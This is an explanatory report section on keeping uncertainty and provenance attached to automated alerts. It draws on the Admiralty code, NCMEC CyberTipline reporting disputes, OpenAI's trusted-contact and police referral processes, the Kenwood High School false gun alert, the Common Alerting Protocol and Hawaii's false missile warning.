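Intelligence services have long had a compact way to record where a report came from. The Admiralty code gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. It began in British naval intelligence, and NATO forces later adopted it.

| Source | | Claim | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
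| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. A gun detector with an excellent record might flag a rifle on stage during the school play, which would be a B5. An anonymous caller might report a man with a gun whom two teachers can also see from their windows, which would be an F1. With only a single "confidence" figure, the guard would not know whether to doubt the source or the claim.

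The code's phrases are as open to interpretation as "likely", and analysts tend to give a source and its claim matching grades, such as B2, which defeats the purpose of having two. An AI alert can often do better by replacing the letter with the system's track record and the number with a plain account of the other evidence: "9 of this camera's last 200 alerts were right. Nobody else has reported a gun." If the system is newly installed, the alert should say that it has no track record yet, which is the equivalent of an F.

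The code's most useful idea is that only another source can confirm a claim. Suppose two gun detectors, each as accurate as the one in the running example, flag the same visitor. If their errors are independent, the second alert multiplies the odds by 47.5, as the first did, and the chance of a gun rises from 4.5% to 69%. If the second alert comes from the same software looking at the next image of the same umbrella, the chance stays close to 4.5%. A guard who mistakes that repeat alert for independent confirmation would call armed police when they should have looked at the camera.

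When several people pass on an alert, recipients can easily miss that the reports repeat each other. A principal, a dispatcher and a parent may all report a gun at the same school because they heard about the same image. Each message should therefore include an identifier for the original image or record, so that anyone who receives two messages can see whether they share an origin.

### Did anyone open the file?

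US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to police around the world. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, over 99% of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Software finds much of this material by comparing each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images.

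The company states on the form whether it viewed the entire contents of the file. Garrett Discovery points out that NCMEC doesn't verify what companies submit, so this answer may be the only sign that a person has looked. In parts of the United States, the company's answer also determines whether a police officer may open the file.

The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already looked at a file, the police may look at it without a warrant, because they learn nothing the company had not already exposed. They may not go further than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states applied this rule to four images a man had attached to an email. Google's software had matched them to images its staff had previously classed as child abuse. Google reported them and NCMEC forwarded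 the report, without anyone at either organization opening the attachments. A police officer then opened all four without a warrant.

The court ruled that the officer had gone further than Google. The report contained only a general label for the images, and the officer learned what they showed by opening them. Google's staff had seen matching images before but not Wilson's. Other federal appeals courts have accepted similar searches, reasoning that a hash match leaves almost no doubt about what the file contains. An officer in one state can therefore act on a report at once, while an officer in another would need a warrant to act on the same report.

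If the company leaves the field blank, a careful officer has to assume that nobody looked at the file and get a warrant before opening it. That can take days or weeks, and until then the officer can't tell whether the file shows a known image from years ago or a child who is in danger now. NCMEC's staff may face the same restriction, because a federal appeals court in 2016 treated NCMEC as a government body for the purposes of search law, although it describes itself as independent of the government.

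An alert marked "viewed" is not necessarily more likely to be right. An exact match to a known image is probably better evidence than a quick look by a tired reviewer. Companies also have a good reason not to open every file, since the work can harm the people who do it. But if no one has looked, recording that takes one click and lets the officer apply for a warrant on the first day. If the field is empty, the officer has to ask the company and wait for an answer.

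### Tips that police could not use

In 2026, US investigators complained that many of the tips they received from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, were "junk". NCMEC also complained about Meta and seven other companies, which together sent 81% of the reports it received in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises what NCMEC told the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, in March.

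| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Duplicates; too little detail about enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Material unrelated to child abuse |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats |
| Discord | 490,000 | Missing locations and account details |
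| xAI | 135,000 | Over 90% unusable until the company resubmitted them |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% gave a location, down from 35% in 2024 |
| Roblox | 65,000 | Child victims not identified in reports about chats |

Most of these are failures to show where the alert came from. The software may have been right about the image, but the police could not tell whose it was or where to look. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police had closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they lacked the information to open an investigation. The newspaper did not make clear whether these percentages covered all of Meta's reports or only the 1.2 million about enticement and trafficking.

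The complaint about Snapchat relies on a selective sample. Police judged over 80% of its reports unusable, but that figure covers only the reports on which they sent feedback, and they may be more likely to comment on bad ones. Snap, which owns Snapchat, replied that NCMEC had ignored its progress. After talks with NCMEC in 2024, Snap had more than halved its reports of online enticement, partly by filing some under other headings, and it believed the remaining ones were more substantial.

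A deeper problem with Amazon's reports was that nearly all of them were false alarms. Amazon's AI division scans public web data for known abuse images before training models on it. In a letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) disclosed that it had reported 1,098,047 possible images in 2025, and that people who checked them later confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250. Amazon has retracted the rest.

These reports also misled the public, because one box on NCMEC's form is ambiguous. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the "Generative AI" box for very different reasons. A company may have found an AI-generated image, a user asking for one, or a real photograph in its training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and the *New York Times* described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. But Amazon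 sent 380,000 of those reports and said that none of them concerned AI-generated material.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, argues that Amazon could have prevented the confusion with a few sentences at the start. It could have said that the reports came from automated scans of training data, that it had set a loose threshold and expected many false matches, and that it knew of no AI-generated images among them. That would have covered the data, the system's settings and the lack of a human check, which are three of the six details in the first table.

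NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed reporting system, but that no form could help if companies chose not to fill it in. Amazon had left out even the files and their hashes. A free-text box is little use to a company that files thousands of automated reports a day, so the form needs a separate option for each meaning, and companies need a reason to choose the right one. NCMEC's annual figures now separate the groups. Of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, Amazon sent more than 1.1 million, while over 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

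### Meta's reply

Meta (2026) answered Grassley in May, calling NCMEC's account disappointing and incomplete and listing changes it had made, many before the inquiry began. For instance, its Instagram reports have included the last known location since early 2025, and its reports give more of the technical data that police need to trace a device.

Meta uses software to estimate whether someone who claims to be an adult is really a child, and it reports suspected exploitation on that basis. Police told Meta that the reports did not adequately explain why Meta thought the person was a child. They could not get a court's permission to request the account's records, because a judge could see only a profile listing an adult's age.

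Meta rewrote its explanation of the software in March 2025 and began including the person's profile text and at least 30 messages from the conversation, in case the person had admitted to being younger. In December it added a label, "Age Assertion Discrepancy", for cases in which the software's estimate is the only evidence of a child. The label works like an F or a 6 in the Admiralty code. It lets police handle these reports after those in which a child has given their age, without Meta having to withhold them.

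In January 2026, Meta also discovered a coding error at NCMEC. The two organizations had agreed on a category for less serious sexual messages, which NCMEC would make available without sending them directly to local investigators, but the error sent them to investigators anyway. According to Meta, fixing it cut the number of reports reaching investigators about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. So some of the "junk" was labeled correctly, but NCMEC's software didn't apply the label. A sender who adds a new field has to test that the receiver's software uses it.

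### How many reports are usable now

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to consider an investigation, usually including details of the user and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it lacks this or concerns an image that many people have already reported. For 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. The two counts add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so they don't show what percentage were usable. A firmer figure is that over 10% of the companies' reports did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place.

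A referral may also contain a file that has been reported before. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. A repeat may show that another person has committed a crime by sharing the file, but it adds nothing to what police know about the child in it.

The companies' reporting seems to have improved since. In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight had made significant improvements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the changes. Amazon now has people confirm a match before reporting it, and adds the web address where it found the image. xAI includes the prompt that a user typed to generate an image. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 old reports with location data and promised to do the same for 54,000 more. The committee has an interest in showing that its inquiry worked,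 but NCMEC had been the companies' main critic and had no obvious reason to overstate their progress. A count of how many of the new reports police could use is missing.

Most of the changes were simple, such as filling in an address or a user's name that the company already had. Companies did not have to make these changes earlier because federal law requires them to report but does not specify what a report must contain.

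### What a trusted contact learns from ChatGPT

A friend or relative who gets an alert about a chatbot conversation has even less information than an investigator. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user nominate another adult for OpenAI to contact if the user may be at risk of self-harm. The nominee has to accept the role first.

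When OpenAI's software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to reach the contact directly. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they think there may be a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, by text message or in the app. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

In the notice, OpenAI tells the contact that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks them to check in, and links to advice on how to have that conversation. It deliberately leaves out quotations and transcripts. Its description of the notice also doesn't mention a probability, the time of the original conversation, or anyone the contact can call with questions.

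The missing time of the conversation could matter most. OpenAI aims to review conversations within an hour, but reviews may take longer. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A contact who learns that the conversation took place nine hours ago might start by finding out where the person is now. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing about what the person wrote.

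There are good reasons to withhold the rest. People may stop confiding in a chatbot, or never nominate a contact, if a parent or partner could see what they said. The contact can also ask the person directly, which the police officer and the moderator often can't do. And a needless call to a friend does hardly any harm, so by the cost-loss rule it is worth making even if most notices are mistaken.

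The argument is weaker when the contact has to choose between actions. Someone who lives two hours away needs to know whether to send a text, get in the car or ask for an ambulance, and "potentially concerning" could call for any of these. The reviewer could convey the urgency without sharing a transcript by choosing from two or three levels, such as "mentioned self-harm" and "mentioned a plan for today". OpenAI could let users decide in advance how much their contact would see, since the user has the most to lose from too much disclosure or too little.

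### What the police learn from OpenAI

An arrest does far more harm than a phone call, so the police need more information than a friend does. OpenAI's process for alerting the police has more stages than its process for alerting a contact. Trained staff assess the flagged account in context and pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI says this investigation uses structured criteria, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

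On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not state which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the number.

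According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, which per quarter is about 300 times as many as the two hundred referrals about violence. A police force could reasonably infer that the referrals about violence are selected much more strictly. But a strict selection can still be wrong most of the time if real attackers are rare enough. The two hundred referrals could include 150 serious plans or 15, and an officer who receives the next one needs to know which is closer to the truth. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but it has not committed to publishing outcomes.

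OpenAI cited a Brazilian case as an example of a referral that made a difference. Rijo summarises a news report on the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to attack the police and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

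If the defence lawyer is right about what OpenAI sent, the objection is serious, even though a defence lawyer has every reason to stress what is missing and the man's messages may be damning on their own. The chatbot's replies could show whether the man was writing a story, whether he or the chatbot raised the subject of violence, and whether he backed away from it. Privacy doesn't explain the omission, because the replies reveal little about the man when the police already have his own words. A referral should include both sides of the relevant exchange, the reviewer's reasons for concern and a note of anything held back.

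### What the system could not see

A lawsuit over the Nashville school shooting alleges that the school's Omnilert system missed the gun. District officials believe this happened because of where the cameras were placed. If they are right, more accurate software would not have helped, but a plain statement of what the cameras could not see might have.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than errors in the software. Suppose the detector in the running example finds 95% of the guns that are visible to a camera, but 20% of guns are never visible because they stay in a bag or come in through a door that has no camera. The whole system then finds 76% of guns (0.95 × 0.8) and misses about one in four, while staff who have read the brochure expect it to miss one in 20.

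Since no alert comes in these cases, the school has to warn staff beforehand. A warning such as "The cameras do not cover the gym entrance or the bus bay, and cannot detect a gun in a bag" allows a principal to post someone at the gym entrance. "No system is perfect" would do as little good as the "lead only" notices on facial recognition matches, because it gives staff nothing to do differently. A school should give a list of these gaps to its staff and the local police but not publish it, since it would also help an attacker.

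Live alerts should include the same information when it affects the search. If a camera loses sight of someone at the edge of the car park, officers should hear that the system cannot follow the person there. Otherwise they may take the lack of further alerts as a sign that the person has left.

The duty to disclose starts with the vendor, which knows how large a gun must appear in the image, and from what angle, for the software to detect it. But the vendor doesn't know where the school's doors are, and the school does, so neither can describe the gaps in coverage alone. Someone has to walk through the building with a replica gun and record where the system fails to detect it.

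### What the law requires

US rules on health records software come closest to a legal list of provenance details. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified software who supply a tool for predicting a patient's condition have had to let users see 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how well it performed in outside tests and how often the developer updates it.

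The rule gives users access to this information but does not put any of it in the alert. Only about half of the readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues opened a one-line definition, so a nurse with a sepsis alert on the screen is unlikely to open 31 fields. The list is more useful to the hospital committee that chooses the tool and sets its threshold. In December 2025, the US health department proposed to remove the requirement as part of a deregulation package. Without the requirement, hospitals would have to demand the same details in their contracts, which a large hospital group can do more easily than a rural clinic.

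The European Union's Digital Services Act gives rights mainly to the people affected by moderation. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether software detected the post or took part in the decision. Platforms, except those run by very small companies, must also publish regular reports on their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.

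None of this guarantees that the moderator handling the flag will see the error rate, although the platform already has to calculate it and could show it next to each decision. The act also requires a platform that suspects a threat to someone's life or safety to inform the police promptly and provide "all relevant information available". That information should include whether a person has looked at the material, but the act lets the platform decide what is relevant.

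## Keep the uncertainty attached when alerts are passed on, updated or cancelled

Even a well-written alert can change before it reaches the person who acts on it, because several people may pass it on and each is likely to shorten it. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. For example, "The image is dark, but that might be a gun" becomes "a student has a gun". Anyone who hears only the second version can't judge the evidence and can only decide how much to trust the speaker.

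March and Simon saw this as partly useful. An organisation could not function if everyone passed on everything, and the person closest to the evidence is often the best judge of it. But that person also gains influence over decisions that formally belong to someone else. If an alert gives a 15% chance of sepsis and a nurse tells the doctor "bed 12 is septic", the nurse has largely chosen the treatment.

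Doubts are easy to lose because the message still makes sense without them. Suppose each person in a chain has an 80% chance of repeating the doubt. After three handovers, the last person hears it only about half the time. When they don't hear it, they can't tell that anything is missing.

### The Cleveland dispatch

In November 2014, 12-year-old Tamir Rice was in a park in Cleveland, Ohio, with a replica gun that fired plastic pellets. A man called the emergency number and said that someone was pointing a gun at people, but that the gun was probably fake and the person was probably a juvenile. The call-taker typed neither caveat into the dispatch system, so the dispatcher could not pass them on. The police heard that a male was pulling a gun out of his trousers and pointing it at people. They drove to within a few feet of Tamir, and one officer shot him within about two seconds of arriving.

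Nobody can know whether the caller's doubt would have saved him. In Paul Taylor's police simulator, most officers who were told that a man "appears to be holding a gun" shot him, although he was holding a phone. But "probably a child with a toy" is more useful than "appears", because it gives officers another explanation to look for. In his case, it might also have led the officers to stop their car further away, which would have given them time to look.

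### Seventeen minutes at Kenwood High School

The same loss occurred at Kenwood High School, in a chain that began with a false AI alert. On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside the school for a lift home after football practice. One, aged 16, was eating crisps. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

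| Time | What happened | What the message conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system sent an alert | Possible gun, for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed it | Cancelled |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | Possible gun, with no mention of the cancellation |
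| After 7:17 p.m. | The resource officer rang the local precinct, because it was after school hours | A suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived | |

The review worked and took about two minutes. But the police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, responding to a report that no longer mentioned a camera, software or any doubt. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Simpson, eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," after they found no weapon.

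Maryland's inspector general for education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reported that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could make someone miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said they had noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the grounds.

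According to the district, only its safety department decides whether to call the police about an alert, and other staff receive alerts "for awareness purposes". That distinction is hard to maintain when a principal sees what may be a gun outside the school. The principal had apparently tried to reach the right people, so a rule to consult them works only if someone answers.

The district also could not show that it had taught staff the rule. Investigators heard that principals were trained in person before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance logs. The inspector general recommended training senior staff and the police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

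The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no racial bias, because it looks at objects and does not consider a person's race. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather disagreed and questioned whether the principal would have reported white students. The inspector general's reasoning does not settle either point. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin in poor light, and only a comparison of false-alert rates would show whether this software does. A finding about the software also cannot rule out bias in the people who passed on its alert.

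### How the district and the company replied

Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reported that the district's superintendent defended using the system that week. The district later accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. It has declined to comment on the lawsuit, which the four students filed on 17 November 2026.

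Omnilert apologised to the students and their families. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026), the company said its system sends people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. It added that school staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that "everyone who received it was notified".

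That may be true, but it would not have been enough. The responding officers heard about the gun from their precinct, so a notice to the original 15 recipients may never have reached them. In defending human review, Omnilert also leaves out that its own reviewers had looked at the image and forwarded it to the school.

*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's charge that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false alerts". That wording goes too far, because the district had a protocol and its reviewers followed it. The protocol was weak because it let someone outside the review restart a cancelled alert. Matthews reports that the inspector general found weaknesses of this kind, which let cancelled alerts reach the police as possible active threats.

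### Two numbers from the case

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Neither the inspector general nor the company has publicly confirmed this figure. Even if the software did, where guns are rare a 90% score can mean that the chance of a gun being present is below 1%.

The lawsuit also alleges, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general actually found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to the police. Some of the others involved replica weapons, so the true error rate could be well below 99%, but the published figures do not show what it is.

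For the principal's decision, though, the 1% figure is more useful than the error rate. Before the district reviewed an alert, the chance that it would need the police was less than one in 100. If the district's reviewers were as accurate as the independent reviewer in the running example, a cancellation lowered that chance to about one in 1,000. Neither figure comes close to justifying sending armed officers. The principal would have needed to see one of these figures, along with the cancellation, while looking at the enlarged image.

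### What a fixed format can preserve

Emergency services already have a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), designed to keep such details together in warnings about hazards such as storms, tsunamis and fires. The current version is *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from OASIS, a consortium that writes open data standards. A CAP alert contains labelled fields that software can read, as well as text for people.

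| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Sender | Who issued the message |
| Message type | Alert, Update, Cancel, Ack (received) or Error (rejected) |
| References | The earlier messages that this one updates or cancels |
| Certainty | Observed, Likely (above about 50%), Possible (about 50% or less), Unlikely (close to 0%) or Unknown |
| Expires | When the message stops applying |

Uncertainty is less likely to be lost from a fixed field than from prose. If someone shortens "possible gun near the east entrance" to "gun near the east entrance", the new wording still reads as complete, so the change is easy to miss. With a fixed field, software can block any message where the certainty is left empty. It can also copy the field unchanged between systems and translate it without anyone having to decide how doubtful "possible" sounds. Software can act on fixed fields too, for example by stopping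 a request for armed officers when the message type is "Cancel".

Google's *Event changes or expiration* shows a real example from 5 January 2013, when a US warning centre in Alaska cancelled a tsunami warning just under two hours after its first message. The cancellation lists the three earlier messages by sender, identifier and time, so someone who had seen only the second could match it to the cancellation without relying on memory or the wording of the headline. The cancellation's urgency is "Past", its certainty is "Unlikely", and its start and expiry times are the same.

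But the message type in this example is "Update", not "Cancel". In a note on its website, OASIS describes "Cancel" as a way to repudiate a false alarm, and the tsunami warning did not become a false alarm when the danger passed. According to notes from a 2014 committee meeting, there are several ways to cancel a CAP message, "each with subtle meanings". A receiving system that looked only for the word "Cancel" would have left the tsunami warning active.

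When a school cancels a gun alert, it should therefore say whether the alert was false or the danger is over. "No gun: reviewers saw a bag of crisps" means that the student did nothing wrong and that officers should not treat him as a suspect. "Over: police have the gun" means that the original alert was right. If the record lists both as "closed", a student who was wrongly flagged could still be under suspicion at the next alert.

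CAP's levels are also too broad for the decisions in the running example. "Possible" would cover both an alert with a 4.5% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance. CAP lets senders add their own fields, so a school system could add one for the percentage and another for who has checked the image. However, a new field is useful only if the receiving software displays it, as the coding error at NCMEC showed.

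When someone passes on an alert by phone, the information in its fields is lost unless someone says it aloud. At Kenwood, the last handovers were a message from the principal and a call to the precinct. A script can preserve that information by requiring the person taking the call to ask "Did you see the gun yourself?" and "Is the alert still active?", and to record both answers before sending anyone. The first question would have shown that the report came from a camera image, and the second would have prompted the principal to look again and check for the cancellation. In Cleveland, a required entry for whether the caller thought the gun was real would have made it harder for the call-taker to leave out the caller's doubt.

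### Hawaii's missing correction

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter and added, "This is not a drill." A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert during a drill at a shift change.

The drill's recorded message opened and closed with the word "exercise" but also contained the words "This is not a drill". The officer later claimed to have believed the threat was real. Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to False Alarm* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, could not tell whether this claim was true.

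Correcting the mistake took much longer than discovering it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* records that Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, checked with the Hawaii National Guard and posted "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter at 8:19 a.m., a minute before the agency's post.

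For the 25 minutes after that post, people who relied on their phone alerts had an official warning but no official correction. Those who had also seen the social media post had to decide whether to believe it or the government's alert. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the delay had made the panic worse.

The agency had cancelled the alert in its software within about five minutes. Cancelling it stopped equipment from broadcasting it again but sent nothing to people who had already seen it. The agency had no plan for correcting a false alarm and no prepared message, so staff had to work out what to send and how while the public waited. According to *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, from the US public safety communications group NPSTC, the state's own report blamed poor software design and weak management controls as well as human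 factors.

Hawaii now has a correction template and requires two people to approve an alert. A second approver makes a false alert less likely but would not have shortened the 38 minutes Hawaii took to correct its false alert. A correction has to be at least as quick to send as the alert, and it has to go through the same channels and make the same sound on people's phones.

In both Hawaii and Kenwood, officials knew the alert was false long before everyone acting on it did. In that time, Hawaii officials sent no correction through the alert system, and the correction at Kenwood did not reach everyone who needed it. The consequences are not comparable, because a missile warning affects a whole state and a gun alert affects one school.

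### Getting a cancellation to everyone

A system can send a cancellation to everyone on its own list, but not to people who heard about the alert from someone on that list. A "forward" button helps if it sends a link to the live alert and records the new recipient, who will then get any update too. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. This would also cover reports that arrive by phone, if local precincts use the same record.

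The lawyers also want responding officers to know that a call came from an AI alert. If the remark in the lawsuit is typical of what the Kenwood officers knew, they worked this out only after the search.

Sending a cancellation doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, which is why CAP has a message type for acknowledging receipt. Matthews reports that the lawsuit alleges the principal had not acknowledged the cancellation notice. If so, the information needed to prevent the mistake was available for 11 minutes before the principal contacted the resource officer. The system could have phoned anyone who had not acknowledged the cancellation within a minute.

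Sending alerts to fewer people makes this easier. If the three reviewers at Kenwood were among the 15 recipients, the other 12 had no decision to make. If each of those 12 independently has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one of them misses it is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). With two such recipients, it is about 10%. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, so somebody was bound to miss a cancellation eventually. Most people who miss one will ignore the alert or ask about it, but a single person acting on a cancelled alert can cause a problem.

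A school could hold back alerts sent only for awareness until the review is over. At Kenwood, the principal would then have received a cancelled alert or none at all. But in a real attack, the principal would have learned about the gun two minutes later. The school should alert people immediately only if they can do something useful in those two minutes, such as lock an entrance, and the alert should include that instruction.

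### Put the status on the image

An alert's status should appear on the image, because that is where people look. A separate text message can arrive while the image fills the screen, as at Kenwood. The word "CANCELLED" and the time should run across the image and stay visible when someone zooms in. According to the Lawyers' Committee, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot. If the status had been on the image, a screenshot taken at 7:17 would have shown the cancellation to everyone who saw it.

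This works only if the image comes from a page that updates itself. Nobody can change a picture that a phone has already saved, so alerts should contain a link instead of an attached image. A screenshot taken before the cancellation would still look like an active alert. Every image should therefore show when it was last updated and a number to call, for example "Under review as of 7:05. Call extension 210 before acting."

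A cancellation should also convey uncertainty. In the running example, the independent reviewer rejects about 197 alerts a day, and one of them is real. "All clear" would be wrong for the real one and might persuade a teacher to ignore a gun in plain sight. "Reviewers saw no gun in this image" is accurate and leaves the teacher free to respond to what they can see.

### Let alerts expire

An expiry time protects people when every other correction fails. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 800 metres in ten minutes, so an image of someone at the east entrance soon no longer shows where they are. If the Kenwood alert had expired after ten minutes, the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, would have been looking at an expired alert at 7:17.

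How long an alert should stay valid depends on how quickly the situation changes. Duke's Sepsis Watch makes a new estimate every hour, so a nurse calling a doctor about a three-hour-old estimate should check the latest one first. A fall alert sent to a man's daughter should not expire until somebody has spoken to him, because he may still be on the floor.

CAP does not require an expiry time. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient may decide when the alert no longer applies, so two people with the same alert can disagree about whether it is still active. A school should always set an expiry time. The screen should also make clear that "expired" means the current situation is unknown. Otherwise, staff could assume that nothing is wrong when an alert has expired without anyone reviewing it.

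The examples below apply these rules to the running example. Each message would also appear on the image.

| Stage | Possible message |
|---|---|
| First alert | "Possible gun, east entrance, 10:42. About 1 in 20 alerts like this is real. Look at camera 14 and tell the control room what you see. Expires 10:52." |
| Update | "10:44, replaces 10:42. A reviewer checked the live camera and thinks this is a gun. About 7 in 10 alerts like this are real. The control room has called the police. Lock the east entrance." |
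| Cancellation | "CANCELLED 10:44. A reviewer checked the live camera and saw an umbrella. Do not call the police about this image. If you see a gun yourself, call 911." |
| Expiry | "EXPIRED 10:52. Nobody has confirmed or cancelled this alert. Ring the control room, extension 210." |

Text messages can arrive late or in the wrong order, so the update states that it replaces the first alert. Otherwise, someone who saw both might treat them as two separate reports of a gun.

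### Give one person authority to escalate

At any time, one named person should decide whether an alert goes to the police, and a deputy should take over if that person does not answer within a minute. If several people can each decide to send an alert, the most worried of them effectively sets the threshold for everyone, even when the others have better information.

This rule should cover only what the alert shows. A teacher who sees a gun should call the police at once, without asking anyone. The principal at Kenwood had only an image that three people had already reviewed, so calling the police added no evidence, but the responding officers could not have known that.

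The Lawyers' Committee goes further and recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This makes sense when someone has only looked at the same image again. But it would be dangerous if it delayed a principal who had seen a gun outside, so new evidence should start a new alert instead of reopening the old one.

Reviewers sometimes cancel real alerts, and a principal who thinks they have made a mistake needs a way to object. The principal should first ring the control room. If neither the person in charge nor the deputy answers, the principal may still decide to call the police, but should explain the whole situation: "A camera system flagged this image. Reviewers cancelled the alert. I think they may be wrong, and I haven't seen a gun myself." Officers who hear that may still come quickly, but they will know to check for a gun before drawing their own.

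## Test the alert with the people who will act on it

Suppose the independent reviewer in the running example has passed an alert, so it has a 68% chance of being right. The full version goes to the school's safety lead, who alone decides whether to call the police.

| Part | Full alert |
|---|---|
| Action | "Call the police. Lock the east entrance." |
| Probability | "68% chance of a gun. 218 of the last 320 alerts like this were real." |
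| Source | "Camera 14, east entrance, 10:42. Gun detector 3.1. Alert 1042." |
| Review | "A reviewer checked the live camera at 10:44 and thinks this is a gun. Nobody has seen it in person." |
| Unknown | "Where the person is now. The car park has no camera." |
| Expiry | "10:54. If you have heard nothing by then, ring the control room." |
| Contact | "Control room, extension 210." |

This takes about 20 seconds to read, which is too long for an officer in a moving car. Some of it is also useless outside the school.

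| Receiver | Shorter version |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher | "Camera alert 1042, not a witness report. About 7 in 10 like this are real. Possible gun, Northside School, east entrance, 10:42. A reviewer agreed from live video. Nobody has seen it in person. Active until 10:54. Check its status before sending officers. School control room: [direct line]." |
| Officer on the way | "Confirm before acting. About 1 in 3 alerts like this is false. Possible gun on camera, east entrance, 10:42. A reviewer agreed from live video. Nobody has seen it in person. The person may have moved. I'll tell you if anything changes." |

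The dispatcher's version leaves out the software version, the exact count and the instruction to lock the door, because none of these affects whom to send. It keeps the alert number in case a second call is about the same image. The officer's version also leaves out the alert number, the expiry time and the school's phone number, because the dispatcher can keep track of those.

All three versions are still guesses about what people will understand. A school can test them in four stages: run the system silently, ask people what the alert means, rehearse with planted alerts, and then introduce it in a way that allows a fair comparison.

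### Run the system silently

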